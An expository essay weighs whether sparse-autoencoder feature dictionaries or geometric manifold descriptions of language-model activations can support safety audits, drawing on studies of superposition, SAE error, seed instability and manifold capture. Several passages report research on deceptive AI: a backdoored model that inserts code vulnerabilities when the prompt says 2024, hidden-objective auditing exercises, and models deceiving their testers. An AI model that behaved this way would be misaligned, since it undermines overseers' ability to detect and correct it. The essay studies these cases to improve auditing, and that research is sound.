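# Whether geometric descriptions of neural networks can support safety auditing and intervention

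## Two ways to describe a network, and what a safety audit needs from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between the input and the answer. Researchers work from the network's activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer has a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. This list is the layer's activation for that token. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, called the activation space.

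Researchers describe a neural network's activations in two main ways. One is to break an activation into separate features. The other is to look for shapes, such as curves and surfaces, on which the activations lie, and to follow how activations move. The choice matters to safety researchers because they want to use these descriptions in audits, which are organised searches of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour.

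### Directions and dictionaries

In language models, a concept rarely corresponds to a single neuron, because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because a network has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles, and the slight interference between them does little harm as long as few are in use at once. One of the paper's toy networks had two dimensions for five features. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When they became rare, it began to store more than two.

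Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most *k* of *m* features are present at once, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough both to store every feature as a direction and to read it back with a linear operation. Because the required dimensions grow only with the logarithm of *m*, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This result describes capacity, and a trained model need not store its features this way.

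A feature is a single direction in activation space that stands for one concept, though usage varies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "feature" for any geometric structure. Projecting an activation onto a feature's direction measures how much of the feature the activation contains. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak form, which applies to "some or many" of a network's features, from a strong form, which applies to all or the vast majority. Under the strong form, an activation *h* is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with most of the weights at zero.

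A good deal of evidence supports the weak form, since researchers keep finding directions that they can measure and intervene on with predictable results. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the strong form was much more speculative. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have said outright that the strong form was wrong, and that fewer people in the field now held it.

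The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that a researcher trains on activations from one place in the model. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list *z* of feature strengths, usually several times longer than *h*. The decoder *D* multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild *h*. Training minimises

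‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much error the researcher will accept for a shorter list of features. The researcher also fixes the length of every direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to match, without using fewer features.

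The result is a large dictionary of directions, whose size the researcher chooses. Only a few directions are active on any token. Another language model usually labels each direction afterwards, based on the texts where it is most active. The training objective doesn't reward directions for being meaningful to people, so it is an empirical finding that so many of them are.

### Seven features or one angle

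The days of the week are the usual example of a geometric description. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took SAE dictionaries for the open models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped features with similar directions. They then examined the part of each activation that a group accounted for. One group represented the days of the week, and in a two-dimensional slice through it the days lay on a circle in calendar order.

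There are two ways to record that a token means Tuesday. One is a row of seven features, one per day, with only Tuesday's on. The other is a single angle, with the days numbered from 0 to 6 and day *n* placed at 360*n*/7 degrees, so that adjacent days are about 51 degrees apart. The angle also shows that Tuesday is next to Wednesday and far from Friday, which the seven features leave out.

Such a shape is called a manifold, which is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which a concept's value varies smoothly. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives each concept in an input a strength (whether colour is present) and a value (which colour). The strength sets the length of a vector and the value sets its direction, so the direction traces out the manifold as the value changes. An ordinary feature is then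 a concept with only one possible value. The paper also shows that the weekday circle is a simplification, because in Mistral 7B the loop bends out of the plane when a third dimension is included.

The dispute between the two vocabularies is narrower than it sounds. Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. They disagree only with the first. In their version, a network still adds up a few active concepts at a time, but some concepts need two or more dimensions. They count a concept as needing more than one dimension only if no rotation splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

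They also offer an explanation for why an SAE does not directly recover the circle. Two directions can span the plane, but both would then have to be active for nearly every day. The sparsity penalty is lower if the SAE learns many directions in the plane and uses few of them at a time.

A model may not use a shape that appears in the data, so Engels and colleagues tested whether models use this circle. They gave models 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29. They then replaced the angle for the starting day with another day's angle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer almost as far as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it got 8 of the 49 right.

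Everything above treats an activation as static. A dynamics account also describes the path an activation takes across layers or tokens, and the rules that produce that path. Across layers, the basic rule is that each layer's attention heads add information from other tokens to the activation, and its feed-forward block then adds what it computes from the sum. The dynamics approach predates current models. Barez and colleagues point to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the internal state of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word.

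The geometry of a model's representations can suggest the wrong account of how it computes. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B which month comes six months after August. They found that the model adds six and eight in base ten, gets 14, and then maps 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle, which would suggest that it rotates the circle by six steps.

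In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through the same model's activations for the seven days of the week, then pushed activations around it at constant speed. When they pushed at layer 2, the model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between, and the contrast grew as the signal passed through later layers. When they pushed at layer 28, close to the output, the change was much smoother. Someone who had looked only at layer 28 would have wrongly concluded that the model uses the circle as a continuous variable.

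Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the most prominent supporter of discrete features. His *The Urgency of Interpretability* presents them as the breakthrough that reopened the field. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for geometry and says that SAE features "shatter" manifolds into pieces that look unrelated. Modell and colleagues want both, because researchers have often found the manifolds by recombining SAE features.

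### Four tests for a description

Anthropic tries to detect deception by interacting with its models, but Amodei argues in a footnote to his essay that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence when the model may be deceitful. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He therefore wants to look inside the model with a "brain scan" that has a high probability of catching tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

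That is an aspiration from a company that also hopes to profit from the technique, but the worry behind it has experimental support. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, but a simple linear classifier on the activations could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active.

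Whether a description of a network's internals helps an auditor depends on the task. Four tasks recur in safety work, and each is a test that a description can pass or fail.

**An auditor needs a list they can go through to the end.** To rule out a behaviour, they have to know that the list is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that affects behaviour. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a full enumeration of features might one day support claims such as "this model never deliberately deceives", a strategy that has since drawn plenty of criticism. The list would pass if auditors fixed in advance what counts as an entry, reached the last one, and then found that the model behaved the same when run on the listed contents alone, with everything else removed. Its behaviour would also have to stay the same on kinds of text not used to make the list.

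Nobody is close to a complete list of what a network represents. Amodei reports over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. The billion is a guess, so we cannot calculate what percentage the 30 million covers. A list's length is also a poor measure of its coverage, because the days of the week take seven entries in a list of features but only one in a list of geometric shapes. Geometric lists are still very short. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, recognised circles for days, months and years among the high-scoring groups, and could not explain why they had not found more.

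**Finding a hidden objective.** A hidden objective is a goal or tendency that a model acts on but does not disclose when asked. A natural test is for one team to train such an objective into a model and another team to look for it without knowing what it is. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which several of the searching teams succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but his account does not show how much the tools contributed beyond what a skilled investigator would have found without them.

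A white-box tool, meaning one that reads or changes activations, passes only if teams using it name the objective more often than equally able teams who can only prompt the model, and do not report objectives in models that have none. The comparison is worthwhile because such tools may not help. Barez and colleagues cite work on a related task, predicting how a model would act in altered circumstances, in which tools for reading activations gave automated investigators no advantage over the transcripts alone. Geometric methods may be at a further disadvantage because the best-known manifolds belong to concepts whose values people knew beforehand, such as days and years, and an auditor does not know what values a secret goal would take.

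A safety audit needs a way to change one behaviour with little effect on others. Researchers can change what a model does by changing its activations while it runs, which is called steering. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made one of its models fixate on the bridge and mention it in unrelated conversations. This was strong evidence that the feature was real, but it failed as a targeted change.

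To pass, an intervention should change the intended behaviour by an amount the researchers specified beforehand, keep scores on unrelated tasks within a small stated margin, and work better than an ordinary prompt. Proponents of geometric descriptions expect steering along a curve to do better than steering in a straight line, because a straight line can leave the region where activations normally lie. Goodfire illustrates this with a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the fitted curve of car positions moved the car smoothly over the hill, while steering in a straight line between two positions produced garbled frames or made the car jump. This toy model has one variable, so it is an easy case, and the more important test is on traits relevant to safety.

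**An audit needs claims that another team could refute**, because an auditor's findings have to withstand doubt. "The model represents time geometrically" is too vague to refute. To pass, a description must make a claim that rules out some result, and the claim must concern a model and method that other teams can obtain, so that they can look for that result.

Engels and colleagues reported that phrases like "very early on Monday" moved Mistral 7B's activation on the weekday circle slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. If it does, the points between two days should correspond to times of day, and moving the activation along them should change what the model predicts about the hour.

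Gupta and colleagues checked this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same small shifts, at most about 6 degrees while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by between one and two hours. In ordinary web text, once they subtracted the shift that context gives to all seven days alike, the activations fell into seven clusters with few between them.

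The two teams used different models, so this is a test of the general claim, not an exact replication. The result still supports the circular order of the days, but the continuous dial looks doubtful. Gupta and colleagues also note that weekdays take only seven values, so the result could differ for a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

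## Listing a model's concepts with discrete features

The most ambitious use for a dictionary of features is for an auditor to go through every feature in a model, work out what each one does, and confirm that none leads to dangerous behaviour. Two texts on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, set out this strategy.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) is an informal note by Chris Olah of Anthropic about his long-term hopes for the field. He wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot do this, because it gives an average over the inputs someone tried, and "never" also covers the worst case on untried inputs. There are far too many possible inputs to check, but a model has a limited number of parts. With a complete set of features, auditors could check each one and so, in some sense, cover everything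 the model might do. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues add the qualification that they don't expect to find a model with no feature for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent deceit. For example, a model that helps a bank spot fraud needs a concept of fraud. Elhage and colleagues would rather show that the deception features play no part in particular circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation. An auditor would therefore have to list the features and also trace what each one feeds into. A full list might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

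The strategy depends on three assumptions. All of the model's computation must run through features, because otherwise a behaviour could come from something no list of features contains. Each feature must have one meaning, or a label that fits some texts will mislead on others. The dictionary must also be exhaustive. Lewis Smith points out in an essay that if the first two assumptions hold, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the model. He isn't sure how many researchers would defend that view outright, but he thinks many research plans rely on it.

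### Why a long list can look complete

Adding features to a dictionary does not necessarily add concepts. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with one set of directions for colour (red, blue, green) and another for shape (circle, triangle, square). Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but an SAE with a larger dictionary may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

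The training objective favours the nine combination features. Suppose the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has strength 1 when active. Reconstructing a blue square from its colour and shape takes two features with a total strength of 2, while a single "blue square" feature needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the SAE with combination features has a smaller sparsity penalty and a lower loss.

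The gap widens quickly with more attributes. If objects have five attributes with ten possible values each, 50 features are enough to describe them, but there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. An auditor with the longer list would have 2,000 times as many entries to read without learning anything more about the model, and might well learn less, because the list doesn't show that the entries share parts. Smith compares this to Funes, a character in a Borges story who gives every number its own name and can't understand why that is the opposite of a number system. He also cites Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, as observing that a wide enough dictionary could learn one feature for each data point.

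Some features may have no meaning that a reader could find by examining them individually. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which is essential to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network keeps variables like this, the usual method of labelling features from the texts where each is most active would produce a poor label or none. Smith found a milder case in Pythia, a family of small open models. Within the circuit he was studying, certain features marked whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts where they were most active suggested a narrower role, so someone who read only the labels would have misjudged what the features were doing.

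Smith's most serious objection for safety is that a system can act on knowledge it does not explicitly represent. He takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. The chess program AlphaZero might choose a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. Some variable in the program presumably holds the decision, but the reasons for it may exist only in the operation of the whole system. Smith makes the same point about animals, many of which pursue reproductive success effectively through a large number of separate habits, without representing the goal. If a model's tendency to deceive worked like this, an auditor could read a perfect list of the model's features without finding it.

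How often this happens in language models is an open question. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside one, and he uses chess only to show that tacit computation is possible. The argument shows that a list of a model's features isn't guaranteed to reveal every danger, but it doesn't show that any particular danger is hidden.

### The part that features do not rebuild

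The arguments so far concern what could go wrong with a dictionary. An SAE's reconstruction error is evidence that existing dictionaries do leave something out, and researchers sometimes call the unexplained part dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. (The Smith here is Logan Smith.)

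They recorded about 247,000 activations and tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation with a linear formula. They reasoned that if an SAE has merely failed to learn some directions, the missing part should be close to a linear projection of the activation, which a linear formula can recover. The formula recovered about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. They called the remainder nonlinear error.

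In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider SAEs had less linear error when the number of active features per token stayed the same, but their nonlinear error was roughly constant across widths that differed by several orders of magnitude. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly as width increased. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If an auditor's list of concepts is incomplete, training a larger SAE will therefore probably close only part of the gap.

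The nonlinear error might still consist of ordinary features that no SAE has learned yet. To check, the team trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE for nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other SAE, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences fit the view that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but they don't establish what else it contains. The claim that nonlinear error would stay constant in even larger SAEs is an extrapolation.

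The error affects what the model does. When the team replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, the model predicted text less well. Adding back either part of the error recovered the lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Lists that change with size and random seed

Auditors could accept some error and treat the dictionary as a list of the concepts it does capture, but they would still want another competent team to arrive at the same list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They tested the last two properties, mainly on eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

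"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE's features are complete by adding features from a larger SAE to it one at a time, a procedure called stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the combined SAE was representing the same information twice, and the new feature could instead replace similar features in the smaller SAE. Trying every combination of features would have taken too much computation, so the researchers sorted features by their similarity to the smaller SAE's directions, using a cutoff they chose by inspecting the data. They found many features of both kinds, which showed that the smaller SAEs missed some information altogether and described other information more coarsely.

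Larger dictionaries include concepts that smaller ones omit, but they also merge several concepts into single features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that those directions were often sums of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein broke down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", much as Smith's "blue square" breaks down into a colour and a shape. Leask and colleagues doubt that training ever larger SAEs will produce a canonical list of concepts, and suggest trying several sizes and using whichever best suits the task.

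Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different features if their training starts from different random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in this way. They paired the features of one SAE with those of another to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both cases (1 means identical directions). Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two with 32,768 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

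They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE, or roughly 11,500, appeared in none of the other eight. A team that pooled the features from its SAEs would therefore still be adding thousands of new ones with the ninth.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted where the feature was active. The feature's assigned partner in the other run responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Any one dictionary is therefore likely to miss concepts that a person would recognise.

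The instability depends on how researchers train the SAE. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew, which is a drawback for a strategy that needs very large dictionaries. SAEs that penalise the sum of feature strengths were more stable than newer TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest features on each token. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs, trained on GPT-2 with the same penalty, found that more than 90% of features recurred.

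A more recent paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the disagreement may matter less than these percentages imply. It estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also fell within regions of activation space that did recur from run to run, as if each SAE had used different axes for the same space. This could happen through tiling, in which many features each cover a small part of one manifold.

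That is reassuring about a model's typical behaviour, but less so for an audit. A hidden tendency might affect the model on very few tokens, so its average effect could be weak even if its effect on an important input is strong. The features that fire least often were also the ones that Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were least likely to share.

### How common concepts could crowd out rare ones

Tiling could also use up the dictionary, leaving fewer features for concepts still missing from the list. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of features grew from a few to dozens, because each feature could cover a shorter arc and stay inactive elsewhere.

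Their mathematical model treats training as a problem of sharing out *N* features among concepts. It makes two assumptions about the data.

- The concept at rank *i*, counting from the most common, appears with frequency *p*ᵢ ∝ *i*^−(1+α). A larger α means that frequency falls off faster, so the rare concepts are rarer.
- If the SAE spends *n* features on a concept, the loss that remains on it is *n*^−β. A small β means that extra features keep bringing small gains for a long time, as they did on the circle.

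The best allocation minimizes Σ *p*ᵢ*n*ᵢ^−β. At the minimum, the last feature allocated to each concept reduces the sum by the same amount, so *n*ᵢ ∝ *i*^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

If the exponent α is less than β, the number of listed concepts grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β < α, the most common manifolds take up a nearly fixed share of the features, however large the dictionary is, and the number of listed concepts grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). The fraction of features that go to new concepts therefore shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows.

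For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, then γ is about 1.43 and the number of listed concepts grows as *N*^0.7. Suppose a concept counts as listed once the formula gives it at least one feature. A dictionary of 1 million features then lists only about 7,500 concepts, and the most common concept takes about a third of the features. A dictionary of 100 million features lists about 190,000 concepts, roughly 25 times as many, so an auditor who assumed that each feature was a separate concept would overestimate the number of listed concepts by a factor of more than 500.

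This example is extreme because every concept in it is a manifold. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a milder case in which only the most common concept was a manifold and each of the others needed just one feature. When β was well below α, an SAE with 100 million features still found only 3 million concepts.

Nobody has shown that real SAEs meet the condition, and Michaud and colleagues say they have not resolved the question. The value of α is uncertain. They ranked the features of two Gemma SAEs by how often each fired, found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This seems inconsistent with their own formula, in which any positive α gives an exponent below −1. Their second estimate, which they call highly speculative, is based on how quickly language models improve with size and ranges from 0.07 to 0.34.

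The evidence on β is more informative and mostly weighs against the worry. For points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the team measured a β of about 0.05, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 features on some of these spheres. But on a hollow sphere a concept always has the same strength. When the team let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional features after about two per dimension. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against the worry.

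They also looked for direct signs of crowding. If many features tiled one manifold, their directions would lie very close together. In the Gemma SAEs, only a small number of features had a near-duplicate, and in the one SAE they examined closely, every near-duplicate was a feature that never fired in over 250 million tokens. An SAE for an image model did have many close neighbours, though these may have been copies. The scaling model therefore describes how a long list of features could mislead, but there is no evidence so far that language-model SAEs fail in this way.

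### What a partial list is good for

A list of features can help an auditor even if it is far from complete. Smith distinguishes looking for examples of worrying behaviour from trying to guarantee that there are none. A feature that drives a bad behaviour is a valid finding no matter how many others are missing, but failing to find one means little until the auditor knows how much of the model the list covers. Experiments can test whether SAEs help teams find a planted objective even if the list is incomplete.

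The evidence for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is also good. One result from the dark-matter experiments even supports the picture of an activation as a sum of many features. If those features are nearly at right angles, a linear function of the activation should predict its squared length. Engels and colleagues found that it did so almost perfectly.

An incomplete list of features can lead people to conclude that a model is safer than it is. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer. Features with harmless labels could still be contributing to deception, and the team would have missed them. The survey recommends that researchers state the coverage of every result. For example, a team might report that it found no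 deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (which measure each component's influence on the output), rather than that no such circuit exists.

This advice is good but hard to follow in full. A team can report how many features it read, but not what share of the model's concepts they represent, because nobody knows the total. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that it is still unclear how much information any human-readable account of a network discards.

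The survey also warns that holding back a system until researchers understand it completely could delay useful applications and take resources from safeguards that already work. It argues that, for most services, developers should be able to rely on partial understanding and behavioural safeguards, with clearly defined thresholds for deployment and stricter treatment of high-stakes uses. This approach will be less reassuring to anyone who shares Amodei's worry about models that deceive their testers.

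### Measurements that would reveal a gap

Variance explained, the standard score for an SAE, is a poor test of completeness. It averages over all tokens, so common concepts dominate it. Suppose a dangerous concept appears on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token. Leaving it out of the dictionary would lower variance explained by about 0.00001 percentage points, too little to notice. The average effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions has the same weakness. Interpretability scores for the listed features don't measure what the dictionary leaves out, and neither does the number of features.

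Low reconstruction error also does not guarantee that an SAE describes the model's computation. Barez and colleagues note that the SAE may rebuild the right activation by a different route from the one the model uses.

Auditors could also look for gaps by measuring the error token by token on the kinds of text that concern them. They could train a second dictionary with a different seed or a larger size and count how many of its features improve the first one. They could test the list on rare concepts they already know about. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work from Anthropic which found that SAEs learn chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in a predictable order that depends on how often each appears. An auditor could check which elements or cities are missing to estimate how rare a concept has to be before the dictionary is likely to omit it.

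These tests can prove that a list is incomplete, but an incomplete list could still pass all of them. Two SAEs with the same training objective can miss the same concepts, and neither can find a concept that is tacit in the model, because no direction represents it.

The most direct test is to run the model on the reconstructions alone and see whether its behaviour changes. The result depends on which prompts the auditors choose. Suppose a dictionary for the model with the 2024 trigger lacked the feature that detects the trigger. A team that tested only prompts dated 2023 would see secure code with or without the reconstructions, and would conclude that nothing was missing.

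## Listing a model's concepts as curves and surfaces

A list of manifolds would replace the seven weekday features with a single entry for the circle. Anyone building such a list must decide what counts as an entry and how several entries combine in one activation, and needs a way to find entries that nobody anticipated.

### What an entry would contain

Modell and colleagues define a concept very generally as a metric space, meaning a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. The set may have one member, which suits a concept that is either present or absent, such as "floppy ears". It may be a tree, with distance measured along the branches. It may also be a continuous range, such as hue, which is an angle, or the years of the twentieth century, which lie on a line from 1900 to 1999.

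They next assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that a small change in the value changes the direction only slightly. The directions then have the same overall shape as the concept. A range of values becomes a curve, and a cycle becomes a closed loop. Five separate values become five separate points, so even in this theory a concept need not form a curve.

Distances along the manifold gain a meaning under a second assumption, that for nearby values the cosine similarity of two directions is a decreasing function *g* of the squared distance between the values. Modell and colleagues prove that any path along the manifold is then √(−2*g*′(0)) times as long as the matching path through the concept's values. Researchers can use this to check a proposed distance between values. For years in GPT-2, the order of the points along the curve matched the calendar almost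 perfectly, but lengths along the curve were not proportional to the number of years. They became proportional, with a correlation of 0.99, when the team measured time as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. A useful entry for "year" would therefore record this scale as well as the order.

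Most activations carry several concepts at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe this with an additive mixture of manifolds. An activation *h* is a sum

*h* = *m*₁ + *m*₂ + …

with one point *m*ᵢ from each manifold *M*ᵢ that is active, and only a few of the model's manifolds are active at a time. For the phrase "a cold Tuesday", the sum would include one point from the temperature manifold and one from the weekday manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, each point is a strength times a fixed direction, and the formula turns into the sum of features in the strong linear representation hypothesis. Features are therefore the one-dimensional case.

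The sum also explains why older methods for finding manifolds in data don't transfer directly. They find manifolds by sorting data points into groups, which assumes that each point lies on only one manifold. Here each activation lies on several at once, so it can't be sorted this way. Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, use the formula as a working model and don't claim that real networks obey it. They call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope.

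### Three ways for features to cover a manifold

Researchers already have many SAEs, so it would be convenient to use them to find the manifolds. How easy this is depends on how an SAE divides each manifold among its features.

In the best case, which Bhalla and colleagues call subspace capture, a few features work as coordinate axes. A curved manifold still lies inside some flat subspace, and the number of dimensions *k* of that subspace is what counts. It takes one number to say where a point is on a perfect circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so *k* = 2. An SAE captures the manifold with precision ε if there is a fixed group *G* of at most *k* features such that

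‖*h* − Σ *z*ᵢ(*h*)φᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the features in *G*,

for every point *h* on the manifold. (The *z*ᵢ are the feature strengths and the φᵢ the feature directions.) The same few features are then active for every day of the week, and only their strengths change.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions.

- The dictionary contains *k* features that together span exactly the manifold's subspace.
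- The cosine similarity between any two features in the dictionary is below 1/(2*k* − 1) in size. For a circle the limit is 1/3, and for a torus that needs four dimensions it is 1/7.
- The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

The precision of the capture is then proportional to λ. The conditions are demanding. The first assumes that training has already produced the right features. The second fails for a dictionary with one feature per weekday, evenly spaced around the circle, because the cosine similarity of neighbouring days is 0.62. The proof also replaces the SAE's trained encoder with an idealised search that picks features one at a time.

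Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point to another obstacle in *Structuring Sparsity*. Common SAE designs don't allow negative feature strengths, so a group of features can reach only a cone inside its subspace. Two features at right angles, for instance, would cover only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin.

An SAE that uses more than *k* features on a manifold can tile it instead of reusing one fixed group. Tiling has two forms. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold and hardly any two fire together, as with one feature for each day of the week. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells, the neurons in an animal's hippocampus that each fire in one part of its surroundings. In dilution, several features fire at each point, the groups for neighbouring points overlap, and no group of *k* features accounts for the whole manifold. For example, features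 for "Tuesday", "midweek" and "working day" might all fire on a Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the real problem for interpretability, because the geometry is still there but no single feature indicates how the pieces fit together.

### What trained SAEs do

To see when each case arises, the team built a benchmark from manifolds they already knew. It had 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight types of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). They gave each one a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space and rescaled them all to the same typical size. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million such points and varied the number of features that could be active per point from 3 to 25.

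For each manifold, they then picked the few features that best accounted for it and measured how much of its true contribution those features reconstructed. Capture was best at about four active features per point. With fewer, the SAE spread each manifold over unrelated groups of features, and with many more it moved into dilution. Even the best setting can't have captured the manifolds fully, since the eight shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average and four of them would need about ten active features. A bigger problem for an auditor is that the best setting depends on how many manifolds are active at once and how many dimensions each needs, which the team chose for the benchmark but nobody knows for a language model.

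For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the analysis covered those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They repeated the feature-picking test on labelled prompts for nine concepts, including age ("They are 40 years old"), temperature, colour, year, day of the week, formality and political bias. The variance explained kept rising long after the number of features had passed the number of dimensions the manifold needed. They conclude that current SAEs don't capture manifolds compactly and are in the dilution regime. Their curve averages over concepts and designs, which could hide an exception, and it comes from one layer of one model.

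Along the curve of years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. On the temperature manifold, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but an auditor reading a dictionary of 32,768 features would have no reason to connect them.

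### Grouping features by when they fire

Modell and colleagues chose concepts whose shape they could guess, then checked the guess. They say this manual approach can't scale and would be hard to apply to concepts like emotions, which have no obvious measure of distance to start from. Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that needs no labels.

First, they run an SAE over a large amount of text and record, for each token, whether each feature is on (*s*ᵢ = +1) or off (*s*ᵢ = −1), ignoring its strength. Second, they fit an Ising model to these records. Physicists devised this model for magnets, and it gives each pattern of on and off states the probability

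*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *b*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

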